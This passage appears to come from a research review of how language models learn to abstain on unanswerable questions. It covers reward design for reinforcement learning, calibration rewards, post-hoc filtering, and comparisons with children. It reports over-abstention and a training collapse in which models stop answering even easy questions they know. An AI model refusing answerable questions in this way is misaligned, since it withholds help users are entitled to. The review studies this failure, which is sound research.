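Real fine-tuning sets contain many thousands of examples, most of which have nothing to do with abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the ones that affect it. They used influence functions, a method for estimating how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The behaviour here was abstaining on 300 test questions, most of which had unknown answers or false premises. They ranked 64,000 examples from a version of the Tülu 3 training data by estimated influence and selected the top and bottom 1,600, each 2.5% of the total.

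One example that the method ranked as encouraging abstention was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response that gave no number because she is fictional. Another, ranked as discouraging abstention, was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with a response that compared them confidently.

Luo and colleagues tried deleting the discouraging examples and giving the encouraging ones more weight, using four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The effects were small and inconsistent, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. When they replaced the responses to the 1,600 discouraging examples with statements of uncertainty, the largest model's correct abstention rose from 47% to 63%. Rewriting the responses to 1,600 random examples raised it to only 50%.

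As with Kang and colleagues' third model, the same number of abstentions can have very different effects depending on which questions they are attached to. But choosing the right examples doesn't seem to have made the models better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Luo and colleagues don't report over-abstention directly, but their other figures imply that it rose from roughly 11% to 24% in the largest model. That leaves d′ almost unchanged, at 1.1 before and 1.0 after. Similar estimates for the other three models show no consistent improvement, so the rewriting mainly changed the response criterion.

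The gains were also unreliable on questions with missing context, where the selected examples often did no better than random ones. This may be partly because the researchers wrote the replacement responses to fit any question. A response such as "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question" doesn't train a model to identify what is missing.

### What reasoning training takes away

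Kirichenko and colleagues found much larger losses in abstention when they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models each was built from. The models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining, so those can't explain the difference.

| Pair | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
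| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

Abstention fell by 24 percentage points on average, or about a third of the original models' rate. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models usually improve most. Some of the drop may come from the test procedure, which cut the models' reasoning short and then made them give a final answer.

These two models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so their results aren't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Learning to imitate long solutions that end in an answer may be enough to reduce abstention. Not every reasoning model abstains so rarely. OpenAI's o1 was about as accurate as these two and abstained correctly 66% of the time, though it has no matching ordinary model for comparison.

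### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. Two had only been through pretraining, and two had already learned to follow instructions. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point and any other response earned 0.

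After training, the models rarely abstained on unanswerable word problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of them before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three models ended at 1% or less. Shi and colleagues call this decline the hallucination tax.

This is unsurprising, because the scoring rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". The model was allowed to abstain throughout, but it never benefited from doing so. Since every problem had an answer, it also gained nothing by checking whether a problem could be solved.

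However, the models had little abstention to lose. Shi and colleagues report that all four began training with average abstention rates between 0 and 20% on unanswerable questions. The researchers counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as abstention, so a model that explained what was missing but still filled in a number would have scored the same as one that gave a number without mentioning the missing information.

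### Adding unanswerable problems

To restore abstention, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training, then the result with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable word problems | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school word problems (GSM8K) | Accuracy, competition problems (AMC23) |
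|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

A small change in the training data greatly changed the behaviour of the three larger models, but the smallest model barely improved on the mathematics problems. It needed training data with 30% unanswerable problems, which raised its average abstention across the unanswerable tests to about 90% with little loss of accuracy. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model already produces occasionally. A model that almost never says "I don't know" will rarely be rewarded for it, so it needs many more unanswerable problems to learn from.

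Adding still more unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on answerable ones more clearly. Llama averaged 25% on answerable problems when half of the training set was unanswerable, compared with 36% when none of it was. Faulty data may explain some of that drop, since about one in eight of the rewritten problems probably still had an answer, and training on those rewarded the model for abstaining when it should have answered.

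The losses on AMC23 are harder to interpret. The test has only 40 problems, so a drop of seven percentage points is about three problems, although Shi and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each. The smallest model lost the most, ten points, but it hardly ever abstained on unanswerable mathematics, so its loss is probably not due to over-abstention. Chance or having fewer answerable problems to learn from may explain that loss and part of the others.

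The school word problems give better evidence that the training taught the model some ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 85% of the answerable problems correctly, so it abstained on at most 15% of them. It also abstained on 85% of the unanswerable problems. If the two sets are otherwise similar, its d′ was at least 2.

No such check is possible for the factual questions, because Shi and colleagues used 1,032 unanswerable ones, such as "where are all aliens located?", and no answerable ones. All the answerable tests were in mathematics or physics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% could mean that it had learned to recognise unanswerable questions in general, as Shi and colleagues believe, or only that it had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like a mathematics problem. To tell which, the researchers would have to ask easy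 factual questions too, such as what the capital of France is.

The repair also teaches only a bare "I don't know", which doesn't tell a user what information to supply. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) added a reward for correctly identifying what is missing or wrong in an unanswerable question. The 3-billion-parameter model they trained with it became better at abstaining and explaining why, and still did well on answerable questions. It was competitive with the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable ones.

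## Can a reward teach a model when to abstain, and not only to abstain more?

Adding unanswerable problems to the training data works only if someone has marked which problems have no answer, but nobody can mark in advance every question that a particular model will get wrong. Researchers have therefore tried changing the reward so that "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer on any question. This could teach a model to recognise its likely errors, or it could only make the model abstain more often on all questions.

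### How group-based training scores an answer

Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's responses to the same question with one another. The model writes several responses, often eight, and an automatic check gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each response:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

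Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Another term, often called the anchor, penalises the model for moving far from its starting version.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives worked examples for two groups of eight responses.

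| Responses in the group | Average reward | Advantage: correct | Advantage: abstention | Advantage: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | −0.75 | none in group | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 correct, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | 0.25 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

An abstention earns 0 in both groups, but training reinforces it on the question the model never gets right and discourages it on the question the model usually gets right. In general, abstaining has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. A one-point penalty for wrong answers sets the same 50% threshold for someone who wants the highest average score.

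The common reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else can't teach a model when to abstain. In the group with no correct answers, all eight responses would score 0 and the model would learn nothing. In the other group, abstentions and wrong answers would both have an advantage of −1, so training would discourage "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions when the model could read retrieved documents.

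| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 49% | 44% | 8% | 47% |
| R-Tuning (fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels) | 48% | 33% | 19% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy only | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 57% | 19% | 24% | 26% |

Per hundred questions, the model trained with TruthRL gave 20 fewer wrong answers and about 4 fewer right ones than the model trained only for accuracy. If the two models had the same knowledge, the TruthRL model withheld about 6% of the right answers it could have given and 51% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.6, which means the model had some skill at choosing which answers to withhold.

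The behaviour also carried over to school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. The TruthRL model abstained on only 3% of the problems and solved 85%, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91% of them.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model +1 for abstaining on questions it had failed all 256 times before training. This made the results slightly worse. They suggest that the labels marking these questions became outdated as the model learned during training, which is also a problem for fine-tuning on such labels.

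TruthRL improved the model partly by getting it to answer more questions correctly. This accounted for most of the improvement on CRAG questions that named the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" On these questions, wrong answers fell from 40% to 17% and right answers rose from about 50% to 69%, while abstentions rose only from 11% to 15%.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

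If the reward sets the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining, developers should be able to adjust a model's caution by changing one number. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The models answered four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and the reward for abstaining varied.

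| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, even a blind guess among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, so it makes sense that neither Qwen nor Granite abstained. As the reward rose, Qwen gradually abstained more often, but Granite went from almost always answering to almost never answering.

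The models' accuracy before training may explain the difference. Granite got 47% right when it had to answer, so always answering would earn it about −0.06 points per question. It abstained heavily in the two settings where always abstaining would earn more than that. Qwen got 67.5% right, so always answering would earn it 0.35 points per question, just above the highest reward for abstaining.

Granite's response was still far from the best possible. With a reward of 0, it withheld about two-thirds of the right answers it could have given. A model that could pick out its better answers would have withheld fewer. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the change in Granite's results is too large to be chance.

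This method also failed on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these problems, even when the prompt allowed it. After reinforcement learning it never abstained, because it had produced almost no abstentions to reinforce.

Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and applied reinforcement learning afterwards. The resulting model abstained on 39% of the problems. They report that it made half as many errors as the untrained model, with accuracy about ten percentage points lower. The comparison with reinforcement learning alone is much less favourable, because the model gave 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred problems but also 31 fewer right ones.

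### Rewarding the reason as well as the abstention

Liang and colleagues trained their small model, Abstain-R1, with a reward that depended partly on its explanations. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3 points, and correctly stating what was missing or wrong earned another 0.7. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. This reward teaches the model to spot flawed questions, but it doesn't teach the model to admit when an answerable question is too hard for it, because guessing scores better than abstaining.

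On the main test, Abstain-R1 correctly abstained on 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9% for the original model, while over-abstention rose only from 19% to 20%. That raised d′ from about −0.4 to 1.3. It was negative at first because the original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 correctly abstained on 52% of unanswerable questions and over-abstained on only 9% of answerable ones. Its d′ was about 1.4, so it distinguished the two kinds of question at least as well as Abstain-R1, which caught more unanswerable ones because it was more willing to abstain.

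Abstain-R1 correctly explained the problem in 55% of the unanswerable questions. The explanation reward accounts for only part of this result, because the model had first learned from worked examples through supervised fine-tuning. Without the explanation reward, the model still explained 50% correctly. Without the fine-tuning, it abstained almost as often but explained only 9% correctly.

Liang and colleagues also removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. Correct abstention rose to 82% and over-abstention rose to 36%, which left d′ at 1.3. Removing the penalty changed the response criterion, much as a harsher penalty did for the children playing for points.

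Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, kept TruthRL's rewards and used the group of responses as a measure of how hard the question is. After the usual calculation, their method adds an amount to the advantage of every abstention:

adjustment = 1 − 2 × (share of attempted answers that were correct)

In the group with two abstentions and six errors, no attempted answer was correct, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. In the group with four correct answers and two wrong ones, it falls from −0.30 to −0.63. The adjustment increases the size of the advantage in both cases but never changes its sign, because TruthRL's rewards already favour abstaining exactly when most attempted answers are wrong.

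The results suggest that this made little difference. On AbstentionBench, TIAR's combined score for correct and unnecessary abstention beat TruthRL's on 17 of 31 sets of questions, about what chance would give. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

### Why a model may stop answering altogether

Granite was not the only model to collapse. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and expressing uncertainty earned a fixed amount in between. Qwen3-8B, which was already good at mathematics, hardly ever expressed uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B, which was much weaker, ended up expressing uncertainty on every training problem when doing so earned 0.5 points or more.

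Some of this abstention is a sensible response to the reward. Llama had solved only 19% of the test problems on average before training, so it should abstain often if answering raises its expected reward only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. But it had solved 46% of the problems in one of the easier sets, and a selective model would have kept answering some of those.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model is given equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and would get 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 82%.

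| Policy | Average points per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.48 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.23 |

The best strategy is to answer only the easy questions, and someone who understood the rule and could tell the questions apart would do that. Training, however, changes a model in small steps towards a higher score. The model's tendency to answer depends partly on features that all questions share, so training it strongly against answering the hard questions also makes it less likely to answer the easy ones.

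Once the model has nearly stopped answering, recovery is very slow. The effect of each training step on the tendency to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 when p is 50% to about 0.01 when p is 1%, and approaches zero as p does. The anchor's pull towards the model's starting behaviour shrinks by the same factor. The average reward still climbs from −1.48 towards 0, so a developer watching only that number would think training was going well.

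Che and colleagues prove that this collapse can happen when answering everything loses points on average, questions share a limited internal signal, and abstaining is an action the model chooses during training. With a one-point penalty, answering everything in the example would gain 0.1 points per question, and the collapse would not occur.

They then tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using factual questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They also tracked 500 separate questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers made the model answer, it was right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that caution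 spread from hard questions to easy ones.

The collapse need not be permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. A developer who stopped training during those steps would have missed the recovery. By the end, the median probability was back at 100% and the average was 65%.

Che and colleagues had the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, which made collapse easy to detect, but they did not test freely written refusals. TruthRL also shows that a model that would lose points by answering everything doesn't always collapse. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5 7B gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG before training. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions and got about three-quarters of those right.

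### A switch more than a dial

Even without a complete collapse, the reward may offer little control over how often a model answers. Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, using three base models and three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, answered 74%, 73% and 73% of one set of trivia questions. In the ninth, the model answered more questions as the reward for abstaining rose, the opposite of the intended effect.

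They also tried more extreme rewards for abstaining with Qwen2.5 7B. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why. If the reward for abstaining drops from 0 to −0.9 in the earlier group of two abstentions and six errors, abstaining beats an error by only 0.1 points. But the group's standard deviation is also ten times smaller, so after the division the advantage of abstaining is still +1.73. When a group contains only two kinds of response, the advantages depend on which kind earned more, but not on how much more it earned.

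Che and colleagues identify a related problem with the penalty for errors. If a model abstains seven times out of eight and answers once, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is one point or nine. Once answers become rare, training therefore encourages answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, even if the developer chose a much higher threshold. Versions of the method that don't divide by the standard deviation avoid this problem but can still collapse.

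The size of the reward matters more when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This may be why the size had a larger effect in the medical exam experiment, where even blind guesses were right a quarter of the time. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and the size sometimes matters for open questions too. When Wei and colleagues tried the same three values on CRAG, abstention rose from 15% to 24% to 34%.

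Zeng and colleagues tried to stabilise the answer rate by comparing correct and wrong answers only with each other and calculating the advantage of abstaining separately. Their formula encourages abstention when errors are common and discourages it when abstentions are common. It does neither when correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are equal in number.

This prevented the collapse. Llama expressed uncertainty on 39% of the mathematics test problems, and the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from 19% to 28%. But preventing collapse does not ensure that the model abstains on the right questions. The formula pushes the model towards a particular mixture of answers and abstentions on the same question, and the method discards any group without both a correct and a wrong answer. The model therefore learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, where abstaining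 would be most useful.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is, so that a developer can decide later which answers to withhold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The reward is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

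where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. It earns 0.36 points on average if it states 60% confidence, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. The model scores highest when it states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is p, an honest model earns p² on average, so it also scores higher by becoming more accurate.

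The reward favours confidence that distinguishes likely right answers from likely wrong ones, as well as confidence that is accurate on average. A model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest could state 60% every time and be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to withhold. It would earn 0.36 points per question, compared with 0.45 if it stated 90% and 30% on the appropriate questions.

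Not every scoring rule for confidence would work here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty, another common rule, has no upper limit. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose about 0.31 points on average by answering honestly, but almost nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.09 points on average, which is more than the 0 earned by the deliberate error.

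Damani and colleagues report that RLCR made models' confidence much more accurate while their answer accuracy stayed strong, including on kinds of questions outside the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning made confidence less accurate. RLCR also did better than separate classifiers trained afterwards to estimate confidence.

Che and colleagues recommend the same general approach as a remedy for collapse. Because the model always answers during training, it can't learn to abstain on every question. In a single run, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer and to report its confidence, then set a confidence threshold for answering. It answered 98% of the test questions, and its accuracy was 94%. However, they used a simple classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so this run doesn't show that the model could state its confidence equally well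 in words.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If confidence can be measured separately, a model may not need to learn to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing abstention training with an external filter that withholds answers when the model's confidence falls below a threshold.

At equal coverage, a method can reduce risk only by correcting wrong answers or by withholding more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Zhang and colleagues call the first contribution answering ability and the second distinguishing ability. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method leaves 70 answered. If the model had got 24 of the 30 withheld questions wrong, 16 of the 70 answers are wrong and risk is 23%. If training also corrected four more errors than it introduced among those 70, 12 are wrong and risk falls to 17%.

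They measured both quantities for TruthRL and for several filters applied to the same models before any reinforcement learning. One filter used the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. A stronger one, semantic entropy, had the model answer the question ten more times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Method | Abstentions on questions the original model got wrong | Net errors corrected, per 100 questions answered |
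|---|---|---|
| Filter: probability of the answer's words | 59.5% | 0 |
| Filter: model judges whether its answer is true | 74.8% | 0 |
| Filter: semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 |

TruthRL was much better than the simplest filter at choosing what to withhold, but no better than the strongest one. Its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly. However, the measure uses the original model's answers, so if training had made TruthRL worse on a question the original model got right, a sensible abstention on that question would count as a mistake.

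This led Zhang and colleagues to develop TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They used reinforcement learning to train a model for accuracy alone, then added a filter to select which answers to keep. The best filter was a probe that predicted from the model's activations whether an answer was right. At matched coverage, TAPS with this probe had an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 lower than UCPO, Zeng and colleagues' method.

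TAPS's small advantage over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. Risk with TAPS was 5.1 points lower on that model, but averaged 0.3 points higher on the other two. TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, but these reused the same nine models trained for accuracy, so they are not independent. TAPS and TruthRL seem about equal on the two models without built-in reasoning.

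A developer using TAPS can change coverage by moving the threshold, and can set different thresholds for different uses, such as a stricter one for medical questions than for trivia. With TruthRL, the developer would have to retrain the model and might still get almost the same coverage.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every setting, but it weakened some of the signals that filters rely on. Llama's answer probabilities and the agreement among its repeated answers often became less reliable for predicting which answers were right. The probe stayed more reliable because the researchers refitted it after training.

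Abstention training can still be useful despite these results. TruthRL matched a strong filter's choices without needing ten extra answers per question or access to the model's activations when the model is in use. Training and filtering can also complement each other. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three sets of questions, though it was worse near TruthRL's normal coverage. A filter can withhold more of TruthRL's answers but can't recover answers the model never gave.

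A filter also can't tell the user that a premise is false or ask for a missing detail, as Abstain-R1 learned to do. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether their filters would catch questions with these flaws. All their experiments used factual questions with known answers, which the models had to answer from memory. A filter that checks whether repeated answers agree might miss a flawed question if the model makes the same unsupported assumption every time. The three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, questions with retrieved documents and tasks for agents to future work.

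## Where does the comparison between children and models hold, and where does it fail?

No published study seems to have given children and language models the same unanswerable questions. Studies of the two also use different scoring rules, so their results can't show whether a particular model guesses more or less often than a six-year-old. *Doctor Fry's test*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks several models about the cricketing record of a Doctor Fry, but only imagines a toddler's reply. It argues that a toddler's blank stare, "I don't know" or unconvincing invention would be less misleading than what the models wrote. This is less likely to hold for yes-or-no questions, because a child's guessed "yes" sounds the same as an informed one.

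Researchers have compared children and models on problems that do have answers, with conflicting results. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues tested eight models on 872 Dutch analogies that 14,006 children aged seven to twelve had solved in an online learning program (*Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*). The models did at least as well as the children, but the models' mistakes were much more like one another's than like the children's. On other analogy puzzles, children aged seven to nine easily beat four leading models, according to the University of Amsterdam's *An 8-year-old defeats AI* (2025). A model therefore has no single "mental age" that would tell us which child studies apply to it.

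*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* comes closer to the design needed. It gave 11 models and children aged seven to ten the same tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions, with both open and closed questions. Researchers could add unanswerable questions to a study like this.

### Is a child a fair standard for a model?

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe models as cultural technologies that are powerful at imitation and help pass on what people already know. They compared models with children at discovering new tools and new causal structures, which they think children can do and models can't yet. If models mainly imitate, a model's "I don't know" may reflect when people write that phrase, while a child can say it after searching their memory.

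In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that even young children can acknowledge not knowing something, whereas models have no metacognition (the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking) and their "I'm not sure" is just a phrase. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and gave reasons. He reports that even when the models reached conclusions similar to people's, the models' reasons reflected patterns in language rather than outside facts or experience. But stated reasons are weak evidence of how a person or model reached an answer, as with the children who justified their answers to bizarre questions.

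Language models appear to have some metacognition. A model must always produce a next word, but that word can be the start of "I don't know". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested what predicted whether GPT-4o would abstain. A calibrated measure of the model's confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or any other predictor. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and a rise of ten percentage points in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. Its abstentions were clearly more than a verbal habit, though this doesn't show that GPT-4o is aware of its uncertainty.

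Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, take a middle position. People and models are both overconfident, and in one comparison on the same task, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Their confidence may also arise in similar ways. Koriat (2012) proposed that people feel sure when the candidate answers they think of agree, and engineers estimate a model's confidence by checking whether its repeated answers agree. But people are thought to form a separate evaluation of their own thinking, which models may not do unless a prompt asks for it. Models are also worse than people at distinguishing their own beliefs from a speaker's.

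Others defend using methods from child research without assuming that models think like children. Frank (2023) argues in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* that developmental methods can help reveal what underlies a model's behaviour. One useful idea is task demands, the extra difficulties of a test that can hide a child's ability. Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

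Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against two mistakes. The first is to treat every failure on a test as proof that the model lacks the ability. They describe a study in which people followed deeply nested sentences better than models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models hadn't. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. The second mistake is to dismiss a reliable method because people don't use it. A model that learned a general procedure for addition would be competent at addition even if its procedure was unlike ours. Millière and Rathkopf think human abilities should guide the search for abilities in models but shouldn't be requirements for models.

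Their first warning applies to tests such as Shi and colleagues', which count only the exact words "I don't know" as abstention. A child would also look worse if the interviewer accepted only one phrase.

### Five likenesses

Like children, models can often identify a faulty question when asked to, but answer it anyway when they aren't. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones when asked to judge the questions, but the models nearly always answered when simply asked them. Even those that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Waterman's children also answered silly questions that they could later identify, but they sorted silly from sensible almost perfectly, while many of these models also called clear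 questions ambiguous. The children's answers also depended on whether the interviewer had seen the event, which suggests that beliefs about the questioner were part of the cause. Su and Cardie didn't vary what the user seemed to know, so their results show a similarity in behaviour but don't establish a shared cause. One finding does hint at a shared cause, because models asked for clarification even less often when they had retrieved passages to read. Perhaps a passage supplies a plausible answer, as seeing two toys did for Rohwer's younger children.

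Telling children or models that they may answer "I don't know" has mixed effects, and can make them too cautious. McWilliams and colleagues found this with maltreated children, and Liu and colleagues with models working as agents. The results were better in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), where a hint that questions might be unanswerable helped models detect the ones that were, usually with only a small loss on the answerable ones. The clearest sign of a common cause comes from *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), in which Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three models logic problems whose answer was always "true" or "false", then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean"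 had nearly the same effect, and one model's response described using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The extra option seems to have acted as a demand characteristic, implying that some of the problems needed it. Children also treat the options an adult offers as clues, so the cause may be the same in both.

Ling and colleagues' conclusion that the models abstained on problems they could solve is only partly true. When the researchers removed the extra option and asked those problems again, the models got about 66% right, and guessing would have given 50%. If the models solved some of the problems and guessed on the rest, they solved only about a third. Much of the abstention was therefore reasonable, even though an unrelated word could trigger it.

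Both children and models can learn to say "I don't know" without learning when to say it. In Gee and colleagues' study, children gave fewer correct answers after practising only on questions they couldn't answer. Kang and colleagues' model abstained indiscriminately after training on labels assigned regardless of whether it could answer correctly. The cause is plausibly the same, because both could succeed in training without telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That flaw in the training would affect almost any learner, so it isn't evidence that models learn as children do. Children and models also seem to differ in how they fail to transfer what they learned. In Brown and colleagues' study, children's success in practice didn't predict whether they used the rule in the interview, while the model trained with R-Tuning applied its lesson too broadly and abstained on most school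 mathematics problems.

Children and models respond similarly to penalties they know about. The children Koriat and colleagues studied and the models Kalai and colleagues tested generally became more cautious, but not cautious enough. Children, adults and models may all decide whether to answer by comparing their confidence with a threshold, which would explain this pattern, and GPT-4o's abstentions fit that account. The comparison fails when the penalty is part of training. A child can apply a rule as soon as they hear it, whereas reinforcement learning changes a model gradually, whether or not the prompt mentions the rule. Che and colleagues observed a model that stopped answering even easy questions, and nothing similar happened in the children's games.

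Questioners can also discourage children from saying "I don't know", as many of the interviewers in Earhart and colleagues' study did. With models, the most important discouragement probably comes before the conversation starts, from the people whose judgments developers use in preference training. The behaviour could look the same, but a child responds to the adult in the room, while training changes how a model responds to everyone.

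### Do people prefer a confident answer?

This last likeness holds only if people dislike abstention enough to affect training. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much people dislike it in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They had 599 American adults each read 18 questions with replies from an AI system and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 replies were abstentions, such as "I'm unable to answer that question," and the rest were either correct or plausible but wrong.

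The reported satisfaction ratings work out to averages of roughly 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for wrong answers and 1.4 for abstentions. People preferred wrong answers to abstentions even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. When the system abstained twice, adding an explanation, such as that it had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, the rise was from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Abstaining also didn't make people trust the system's other answers more.

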